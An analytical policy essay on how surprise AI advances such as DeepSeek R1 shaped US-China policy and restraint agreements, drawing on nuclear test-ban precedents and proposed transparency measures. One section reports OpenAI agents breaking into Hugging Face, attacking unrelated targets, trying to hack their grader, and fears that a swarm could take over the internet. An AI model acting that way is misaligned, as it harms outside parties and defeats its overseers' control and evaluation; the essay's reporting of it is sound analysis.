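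Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the markets reacted. Stargate's builders had broken ground in Texas in 2024. The Action Plan appeared in July 2025 because of a deadline in Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed four days before the crash. DeepSeek may have influenced the plan's contents, which encouraged American open-weight models and told officials to test Chinese ones for Communist Party bias. In its advice to the plan's drafters in March, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The same letter asked for things the company wanted anyway, such as freedom to train on copyrighted work.

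The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February had been scheduled for months. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. About sixty countries, including China, signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Vance also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which could have been aimed at DeepSeek, though his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. His hostility to regulation was already in the January order.

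Export controls are the hardest case. Trump had ordered a review of them on 20 January. Days after the crash, the leaders of the House select committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the existing limits. The government restricted the chip in April. Nvidia told investors that the restriction might cost it up to $5.5 billion, and that the government had said it was worried the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the government reversed the decision, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. If alarm over DeepSeek led to the April restriction, it was not enough to keep the restriction in place during a trade negotiation.

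Members of Congress introduced bills quickly, but neither Hawley's bill nor the ban on government devices had become law by the end of July.

The order of events can make OpenAI's releases look more like a response to DeepSeek than they were. On the night of the crash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "pull up some releases", and o3-mini came out four days later. But OpenAI had announced that model in December and planned to release it at the end of January. GPT-5, which Altman said in February was months away, did not arrive until August. DeepSeek more clearly affected OpenAI's openness. Altman said at the end of January that the company had been on the wrong side of history about publishing its models, and in August it released open weights for the first time in years.

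DeepSeek mostly gave people who already had a policy an argument for it. This is only weak evidence about how a surprise would affect a restraint agreement, because the Trump administration had decided on speed before the crash and had little restraint left to abandon. A government that was holding its companies back when R1 appeared would have had much more room to change course.

### Two views of the American lead

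Analysts also drew whatever lesson suited the policies they favoured. Within days of the crash, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less. The next day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) said it was shortsighted to call the controls futile. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that the controls should be smarter. Michael Horowitz, one of the fellows Froman consulted, thought that controls generally just buy time, and that with this generation of models, moving first might bring only a limited advantage.

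The best-known argument for tighter controls came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. Two days after the crash, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's releases had made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He had already called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

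Amodei thought DeepSeek was still behind. In a passage quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he said its performance was close to that of American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost. The cost did not surprise him much either. He argued that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, for a few tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek was not doing for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer for over a year. He said the news for people just discovering it was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier.

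Amodei's case for export controls rested on AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, one reader objected that China and several others could steal the first such models almost immediately. A reply in the same thread was that a thief would still need chips to run them.

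Amodei assumed the United States had a short lead in models, which depended on a much longer lead in chips. The lead in models could last, and even grow, if Washington protected the lead in chips.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They doubted that China had reached parity. OpenAI had already announced o3, which was well ahead of R1, and had claimed without public evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, training its model on the outputs of an OpenAI model. But they argued that if China had reached parity, the United States should race less.

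The contest has been compared to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run against an opponent at the starting line, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can.

A little algebra makes the condition explicit. Let winning be worth *V*, losing cost *L*, the status quo be worth 0 and *p* be the chance of winning. Racing beats a truce only if

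*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, that is, if *p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

If winning is worth *V* and losing is four times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only when its chance of winning is above 80 percent. At 90 percent it gains 0.5 *V* on average, and at 50 percent it loses 1.5 *V*. A surprise that lowered American estimates from 90 to 50 percent should therefore make the United States switch from preferring a race to preferring a truce.

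Many advocates of racing think each extra step ahead in AI is worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib accept this for the sake of argument. In their illustration, an AI 5 percent better than the rival's might win an extra 5 percent of world output, and one 10 percent better might win 20 percent. A country that is already ahead then has good reason to keep investing, but a country level with its rival has the least to gain from its next investment, and the rival can cancel that gain by investing too.

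The argument seems right about what evenly matched rivals should want, but it does not settle whether they could keep a truce. The models of Emery-Xu and colleagues and of Gan suggest that keeping one would be difficult, since close rivals are tempted to cut safety and are the hardest to deter. A surprise that reveals near parity could therefore make an agreement both more attractive and harder to keep.

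Goldstein and Salib's remedy is a joint laboratory, run by an American and a Chinese chief executive and open to both governments. As long as it had the best models in the world, neither country would need to know much about what the other's laboratories were doing. This is a sensible way to reduce the need for inspection, but it depends on both governments believing that nobody has anything better, so a release like R1 from another laboratory would severely test it.

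Goldstein and Salib disagree with Amodei largely about how long the American lead can last. Amodei thought export controls could preserve and widen it, whereas Goldstein and Salib thought it might already be gone and that China could match any extra effort to regain it. So far the compute figures support Amodei's view. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an analysis that Anthropic cited in a May 2026 policy paper put Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, at 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The lead in models has stayed much shorter than one would expect from those figures, which Anthropic blames on smuggled chips, rented American compute and distillation.

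Goldstein and Salib have since come to trust persuasion less. In October 2026, their *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argued that Beijing would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use threats to get a mutual one.

### Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The response to Kimi K2 suggests that surprise advances don't reliably cause alarm. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model on Friday 11 July 2025. It had a trillion weights, more than DeepSeek's V3, and some commentators called it another DeepSeek moment. Nvidia's shares closed about half a percent lower the following Monday, whereas they had lost about 17 percent after R1. They rose about 4 percent on the Tuesday, when investors learned that Nvidia expected to sell H20s to China again. Washington was thus loosening its chip controls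 within days of a Chinese advance, though it would be rash to say that K2 caused this, or that R1 caused everything in the first half of the year.

Such a small reaction has at least three possible explanations. Investors may have grown used to Chinese successes, so an equal surprise bothered them less. They may have been less surprised, because R1 had already raised their expectations. Or the market may have changed, so a cheap and capable model no longer looked like bad news for Nvidia.

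The last two explanations have more support. The news Amodei had described in January, that a Chinese company could build models near the frontier, was no longer new when K2 came out. K2 also lacked the long visible reasoning that had made R1 a novelty. Investors had sold Nvidia shares in January partly because they feared that efficient training would reduce demand for chips. Atalan, writing for CSIS after the crash, predicted the reverse because people tend to use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. Investors seem to have accepted that view by July, when Nvidia had just become the first company worth $4 trillion. Share prices alone cannot show which explanation is right, especially when the evidence is one quiet Monday.

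The same comparison isn't possible for the preview of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 or Kimi K3 later that year, because reliable price figures are lacking. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have shifted to cheaper options such as V4 Pro and K3's low setting. China Daily, a state newspaper, has cited DeepSeek and K3 as proof that American attempts to hold China back have failed.

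American politicians do not seem to have got used to Chinese competition. In September 2026, Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, found a similar attitude on a visit to Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she writes that people still described China as catching up or possibly winning, although evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones all year. Many, she writes, "are still living in the DeepSeek shock" and suspect that the benchmarks miss something or that China has a hidden advantage.

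Her evidence comes mostly from conversations, but her account would explain why markets barely reacted to K2 while officials stayed anxious. Investors' returns depended on demand for chips, and they learned within months that it was growing. Officials worried about national power have no similarly quick way to find out if they are wrong.

### Shocks that revealed danger

The most alarming AI event of 2026 came from an American company rather than a Chinese one. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same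 faults could take over the internet.

In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt training. One reason was the break-in. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Within 48 hours the heads of SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had endorsed his proposal, including OpenAI's Altman, who had promised after DeepSeek to bring releases forward.

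The contrast is suggestive, but the warning about sequence applies here too. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun recalled an end-of-July open letter about pacing and said that the break-in was not a huge story by mid-August. People were much angrier about data centres at the time. An Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, then resigned with a public warning that spread far beyond the industry. The break-in strengthened a movement that had already begun, much as DeepSeek strengthened the campaign for export controls.

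China's weakness may also have helped. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought Amodei's timing was good partly because two American companies dominated the frontier and China was "too far behind" for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. If so, the calls to slow down depended on China not making a surprise advance. If K3 had matched the best American models in August, the same break-in might have led to a different essay.

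Governments responded less strongly than executives. Within 72 hours of the essay, Trump called fear of AI a hoax. Later in September the White House took steps towards the incident hotline with China, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps resembling Amodei's first proposal, that independent evaluators should work inside every frontier developer, but neither limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

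The break-in also differed from R1 in that it involved an American company. Americans saw that company lose control of its agents, and slowing down was an obvious response. A similar accident at a Chinese laboratory would have shown that the laboratory's AI was both dangerous and capable, and Washington might have paid more attention to the capability.

### China as a condition for slowing down

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down further. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because the projects would run risks that American companies are avoiding and, if they escaped those risks, could dominate democracies militarily.

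Amodei's rule makes restraint vulnerable to surprise because the permitted slowdown depends on the latest estimate of China's position. Suppose American companies believe they are seven months ahead and agree to slow down by five. A Chinese release then convinces them that the lead was only three months. Nobody has broken a promise, and the danger that justified the slowdown is as great as before, but their slowdown is now two months longer than the rule allows. If they had found that the lead was ten months, they could have slowed further.

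For that reason, Amodei wants to widen the lead before negotiating. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and protection against theft and distillation. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to agree on limits later. They could start by banning AI assistance for biological weapons, then agree to test powerful models before release, and later perhaps accept a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

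China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, two days after the essay was published. China Daily called the proposal a response to Chinese competition and said that a global framework without China "is not quite global". But it also said that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

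Qian objects that no lead will ever feel big enough. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would make the country comfortable with pacing, but when she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Bauschard points out that "lead" is vague, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. He also worries that if the American lead widened, Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the gap became permanent. I find Qian's objection more damaging for an agreement, because if officials cannot say what lead would satisfy them, a surprise that barely changes the facts could still persuade them that they no longer have it.

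A more hopeful argument is that Amodei has set the limit too low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They save those months by distilling American models, buying training data after it becomes cheap, and copying proven methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to copy, and the gap might hardly change. There is little evidence for this estimate of how much copying helps, but if it is roughly right, the United States could slow by more than its measured lead without falling behind. However, a surprise like R1, which many observers credited to China's own engineering, would also cast doubt on how much Chinese developers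 depend on copying.

Amodei repeated his condition in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he rejects stopping or pausing, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants coordination with China alongside export controls.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have it resume development as slowly as possible without losing.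 This fallback would also depend on an estimate of China's progress, which a single release could upset.

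## Earlier arms agreements that met a surprise

No AI restraint agreement has yet faced a surprise, but several limits on nuclear weapons have. In each of the three cases below, a state tested a bomb while a limit was in place, and the other states that had accepted it had to decide whether to keep observing it. The first limit collapsed, and the other two lasted.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

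By the late 1950s, fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular around the world. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Americans, Soviets and British held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the others did too, while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They signed nothing, and all three hurried through a last round of tests before then.

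The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the deadline. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that this freed the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue its own suspension "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped, and the moratorium continued despite this first breach.

Over the next year the commitment became looser. In August 1959 Moscow promised not to test unless the Western powers did (The Press, *Atom Tests*, 1959). Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse at the end of December and promised only to announce any tests beforehand (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). After that the moratorium was little more than separate statements by each side, with no inspectors to check them.

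France had taken no part in the talks and broke no promise when it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. The yield was equivalent to 65,000 tons of TNT, according to *Gerboise Bleue*, a short account named after the test. The test cannot have surprised Washington much, since American intelligence had followed French nuclear work from the 1940s, as *Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (Richelson, 2006) describes. Neither superpower responded with a test of its own, and that spring their negotiators agreed on the outline of a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests. The chance of a deal was lost in May because the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

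France later gave the Soviets an excuse to resume testing. In May 1961 the Soviet delegate in Geneva threatened to do so if France or any other Western power tested again, according to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961). He claimed that Britain and the United States benefited from the French results, which both countries denied. But France held no more tests before the Soviet Union resumed. The American delegate pointed this out on 9 September, according to a chronology in an archive kept by ICAAD, an advocacy group. Khrushchev was still complaining that any NATO member's results went into a common pool.

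American intelligence analysts thought Khrushchev had stronger reasons for testing. In a document dated 7 September, published by the State Department Office of the Historian as *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, they wrote that the Soviet military wanted tests to develop missile defences and new warheads, and that Western firmness in the Berlin crisis had probably settled the timing. They thought the decision was made in late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites, and did not mention France among the motives.

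They were guessing about a closed government, but Khrushchev's remarks fit their account fairly well. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he told McCloy, President John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on 26 July that Soviet scientists wanted test explosions for a 100-megaton bomb. He had told the scientists that the Americans might resume testing first, which would help. The physicist Andrei Sakharov urged him that month not to resume testing, and Khrushchev was outraged, according to the biographical site sakharov.space.

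The Americans were also thinking of resuming tests, and did not know whether the Soviets had been testing underground all along. In July 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy that some Soviet activity looked suspicious but fit equally well with work that involved no tests, so it did not justify greater suspicion. The Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* also estimated that the Soviets could gain technological superiority in as little as three to four years if they tested extensively in secret while the United States abstained. The panel thought big surprises were unlikely in strategic warheads but quite possible in smaller battlefield weapons, and considered none of the proposed American tests urgent.

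Kennedy had faced the choice of whether to resume nuclear testing since the spring. A memorandum of April 1961, in the Office of the Historian's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, gave the arguments on both sides. If the United States resumed first, it would take the blame for restarting the arms race and give the Soviets a chance to overtake it openly. If it waited, it would prolong an unenforceable moratorium, and a secret tester might make a breakthrough and never disclose it. By 8 August Kennedy had more or less decided. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he told the council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

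On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, which spared Kennedy the embarrassment of going first. The announcement shocked the public, but the American government had learned of it through intelligence channels and answered about two hours later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The first Soviet test came on 1 September. On 5 September, Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first American explosion followed in the middle of the month. The United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962.

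Kennedy described what the Soviets had gained in a March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962). They had carried out more than 40 tests, one of them 58 megatons by his figures, and had made substantial progress on light, powerful warheads. This had not given them superiority. Kennedy had called the American arsenal "wholly adequate" the day after the Soviet announcement (*White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council*, 1961). But he feared what a further Soviet series might achieve if the West stood still, and he thought deterrence would suffer if the Soviets "even appeared to surpass us".

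Kennedy's advisers disagreed about the danger. Wiesner wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that he saw no critical need for atmospheric tests. Time's *The Atom The Grimmest Meeting* described a glum group of officials who had just heard that Soviet bomb design was almost equal to American design.

A surprise probably did not end the moratorium. Khrushchev had apparently decided to resume testing by late July, and Kennedy was close to the same decision in early August, before either had seen any new advance by the other. Military pressure and suspicion had worn down a loose commitment. But the Soviet tests determined what Kennedy would accept afterwards. He said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections, partly because a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting to run an experiment that might never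 happen.

Disagreement over inspections then blocked a complete ban. Kennedy would consider as few as five or six inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. So in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left underground tests legal and required no inspectors.

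### China's test of October 1964

One aim of the new treaty was to put pressure on China, which was close to having a bomb. Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and his officials considered joint military action with the Soviets against the Chinese programme. Harriman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, told Washington during the treaty talks that he was using the subject of nuclear proliferation "to hammer away at China". Khrushchev did not go along, arguing that the Chinese would be more restrained once they had the bomb. Ray Cline of the CIA had correctly doubted in 1962 that Moscow could get Beijing to change course.

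China exploded its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. China had refused to join the treaty, so the test did not violate it. The American government had announced beforehand that a test might be coming, but the debris surprised its scientists. They had expected a plutonium bomb and found uranium-235, which meant China had learned to enrich uranium sooner than they thought.

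None of the treaty's parties left. The United States had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads and could still test underground, and one Chinese bomb gave it little military reason to do more. American officials worried instead that China's neighbours would want bombs of their own. Two days after the test, President Lyndon Johnson promised American support to any country without nuclear weapons that faced nuclear blackmail.

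Johnson's officials disagreed about what to do next. Some thought that nuclear weapons would spread anyway and that an Indian or Japanese bomb might even be useful against China. Others wanted a worldwide treaty to stop the spread. The Soviets would not sign one while Washington was offering its European allies a share in a joint nuclear fleet, and withdrawing that offer would annoy West Germany. In November Johnson gave the question to a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. In January 1965 the committee unanimously recommended a much stronger effort against the spread, including a treaty and pressure on individual countries. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, disliked the report, and Johnson kept it secret.

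Even so, the United States put forward a draft treaty that August. The plan for a joint fleet lapsed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It allows nuclear weapons to the five states that had tested them by the end of 1966, including China, and the other parties promise not to acquire any. Historians disagree about how much the Gilpatric Committee contributed. China's test did not inspire the treaty, since the United Nations had called for one in 1961, but it probably made the matter more urgent. Like DeepSeek's effect on export controls, the surprise helped people who already favored a policy. The effect was also slow, with nearly four years between the test and the signing.

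### India's test of May 1974

India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, began looking into nuclear explosives soon after the Chinese test. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. This time American intelligence had given no warning.

India's 1974 nuclear test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed, or the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which it had joined and complied with by testing underground. But the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Canada considered the test a breach of trust, while India argued that a peaceful explosion counted as a peaceful purpose.

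Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within four days of India's 1974 test. The United States responded more mildly and kept selling India reactor fuel for several years. The most lasting response came from the countries that sold nuclear equipment. Later in 1974 a group of them published a list of goods that they would export only under international safeguards. In 1975 seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and by 1977 they had agreed on stricter common guidelines. France took part although it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test was only one cause of these controls. Suppliers had been working on the export list since 1971, and they were also uneasy about French and West German plans to sell plants that could help a buyer make bomb material.

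The Non-Proliferation Treaty held and gained members, with West Germany and Italy ratifying it in 1975 and Japan in 1976. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of how past treaties let members withdraw, Finke (2026) records that only North Korea has ever invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause, first in 1993, before changing its mind, and again in 2003.

This record makes the treaty look somewhat stronger than it was. Pakistan had the most to fear from an Indian bomb, but it had not joined the treaty, so it could not withdraw. It had started a weapons programme in 1972 and pushed it harder after 1974. If Pakistan had been a party, India's test might well have led it to withdraw.

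### Why one limit collapsed and the others lasted

In the three cases, a test strained a limit at least five times. The sizes of the gains in the table are rough judgments.

| Test | Limit in force | Who tested | Military gain | What others could do without leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, November 1958 | Informal moratorium | A party | Small | Protest and wait | Limit held |
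| France, 1960 | Informal moratorium | An outsider | Small beside the superpowers | Little, but little was needed | Limit held |
| Soviet Union, 1961 | Informal moratorium | A party | Substantial but not decisive | Nothing that matched it | Limit collapsed |
| China, 1964 | 1963 treaty | An outsider | Small beside the superpowers | Test underground, reassure allies, negotiate a new treaty | Limit held |
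| India, 1974 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | An outsider | Small beside the superpowers, large beside Pakistan | Tighten exports | Limit held |

Both treaties lasted and the informal moratorium did not, but this is weak evidence that states should put their promises in a treaty. The moratorium also survived France's test, and neither treaty faced anything like the Soviet series of 1961, in which one of the main parties openly broke the limit more than 40 times. After 1963, the superpowers' underground tests sometimes leaked radioactivity across borders, which the treaty forbids, and no state withdrew over this. That suggests a treaty can survive small breaches, as the moratorium did in November 1958.

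It seems to have mattered more who tested. An outsider's test leaves the parties' promises to one another intact, but a party's test shows the others that its promise was worth little. The scale of the testing mattered too. The Soviet government broke the same kind of commitment twice, and Eisenhower could overlook a few late tests, but Kennedy could not overlook a long series during the Berlin crisis.

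An agreement can collapse even when the rival's gain is small. Kennedy resumed testing within weeks of calling his arsenal adequate, partly because he feared how inaction would look. The moratorium left him no smaller way to respond in kind to Soviet testing. After 1963 an American president who felt pressure to respond could order more underground tests, and after 1974 the exporting countries could tighten their rules. In both cases governments could respond visibly without leaving the agreement. This is perhaps the most useful lesson for anyone drafting an AI agreement, but the evidence for it is thin, because the one agreement that collapsed differs in several ways from those that survived.

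These cases also do not show how often a surprise breaks an agreement. One collapse in five gives a rate of 20 percent, but even if the five were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about half a percent to 72 percent. They are far from a random sample, since they come from one technology, involve many of the same governments and are well known partly because of what followed.

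### Where AI differs from nuclear testing

A nuclear test happens at a particular moment, and instruments can often detect it from far away. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. AI progress has no comparable moment, because a developer improves its models through many experiments. Most of this work is private, and the developer decides what to publish and when. American scientists learned from the debris what China's bomb was made of, but outsiders cannot learn from a model's weights how it was trained, even when the developer releases them.

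The nuclear testing moratorium that the Soviet Union broke in 1961 was weakest where monitoring was poor. Small underground tests could escape detection, and the Soviets had prepared their test series in secret for months. A compute ceiling would similarly be weakest against research into better algorithms, which is hard to monitor.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ more in how much time a rival has to respond. Panofsky's panel thought the Soviets would need at least three to four years of secret testing to gain superiority, so the United States had time to spend nearly eight months preparing for atmospheric tests. In Gan's baseline model, if the leader took eight months to restart, its response window would be too short from the first day.

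AI also spreads faster. Ten years passed between China's first test and India's, and exporters could slow the next country because a bomb requires bulky equipment that few sellers make. Few sellers make advanced chips either, so the suppliers' guidelines of the 1970s are a reasonable precedent for controlling chips, but a poor one for controlling published model weights, which anyone can copy.

This makes outsiders more dangerous to an AI agreement than they were to the nuclear ones. No new nuclear power came close to matching the superpowers with its first test. The superpowers had an enormous lead over France, China and India, and could keep their agreements without losing that lead. Finke considers a country outside an AI agreement that has been well behind and then obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. That run would put it roughly level with the leading members.

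## Transparency that makes advances less surprising

Parties to a restraint agreement could tell each other what they are building, so that officials can plan for an advance before it happens. DeepSeek's example casts some doubt on this idea, because the company had published a great deal before January 2025 and its success still came as a surprise.

### What DeepSeek had already published

In February 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement-learning method it later used to train R1. Its May report on V2, an open-weight model, described two designs that V3 would also use. One compresses what a model has to hold in memory as it writes, and the other activates only a small part of the model for each token (piece of text). According to the report, training V2 on a trillion tokens took 172,800 chip-hours, 42.5 percent less than the 300,600 needed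 for the company's previous large model. DeepSeek priced V2 at about a seventieth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo and started a price war in China.

On 20 November 2024, two months before releasing R1, DeepSeek put a preview called R1-Lite online. The company claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1-preview, then ten weeks old, on two mathematical tests, and promised to release open weights later. In its December report on V3, DeepSeek disclosed that it had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

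Specialists noticed DeepSeek's progress. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, drew attention to V2 and its price in May. In November ChinaTalk translated a long interview in which Liang said his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on the day V3 appeared that DeepSeek had trained it on "a joke of a budget". Amodei's company had been following DeepSeek for over a year.

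Secrecy therefore explains little of the surprise, since most of what alarmed investors in January was already public.

Carelessness does not explain all the rest. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that warnings of an attack are easy to recognize afterwards but hard to pick out beforehand from the many false or irrelevant ones. Chinese companies released many models in 2024, often claiming they rivaled American ones, and Alibaba published its own reasoning preview a week after R1-Lite. Someone in Washington would have had to work out that DeepSeek's claims were the ones that mattered and then persuade people with more urgent business. Publishing more would not have helped much with that. A formal notice from another government might help, because an official has to receive it and decide who else should see it.

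### What the parties could tell each other

The main options differ in what a party discloses, who receives it and when.

| Measure | What a party discloses | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Size, starting date and general purpose of any run above a threshold | Other governments, before the run starts |
| Notice before release | What a finished model can do, and who will be able to use it | Other governments, some weeks before release |
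| Shared evaluation results | Scores on tests that the parties have agreed on | Other governments or a joint body, at fixed intervals |
| Technical exchanges | Testing methods, and explanations of published work | Scientists on the other side, continually |
| Incident channel | An accident or loss of control, and the response to it | Other governments, as soon as possible afterwards |

Notice of training runs has a close precedent. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. In AI, notice would keep a rival from surprising others with a much larger model than they knew it was training. V3's final run took about two months, so notice at the start would have given other governments at least that long to prepare.

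However, the usual reporting thresholds would not have covered R1. President Biden's 2023 order required American companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union requires notice at 10^25. If Scher and colleagues' estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 is right, its training used 4% of the American threshold and 40% of the European one. Compute thresholds are least effective for detecting surprises that come from algorithmic efficiency. A much lower threshold would cover more of them, but governments would also receive so many notices about unimportant models that they could easily overlook the important ones.

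Notice also changes how suspicious a surprise should look. In the earlier example, a government began with a 5 percent suspicion that its rival was cheating, and a surprise raised that to 17 percent. Now suppose that an honest rival gives notice of nine in ten such advances, while a cheat gives notice of only one in four, under some innocent description. After an advance that the rival had announced, the suspicion is about 5.5 percent, hardly higher than at the start. After an unannounced one it is 61 percent:

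P(cheating | unannounced surprise) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.015 / 0.0245 ≈ 61%

A notice requirement makes honest advances much less alarming, as long as companies file their notices properly. But a company that forgets to file one could cause a worse crisis than if the parties had never agreed to give notice. Drafters would probably want a grace period for late notices.

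Notice before release would address the surprise caused by a public launch. A president who had heard about R1 three weeks before its release could have explained it to the public on the day it came out. But notice would not help with a model that a rival never plans to release, which is the kind a government would fear most in a breakout.

Shared evaluation results would help when one side misjudges the other, as the Americans did when they believed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. If both sides run the same tests every six months, each sees its rival's steady improvement as a series of small steps instead of one large one. A network of government testing institutes, founded in November 2024 without China, has run joint tests of this kind. But each party chooses which model to submit and might hold back its best.

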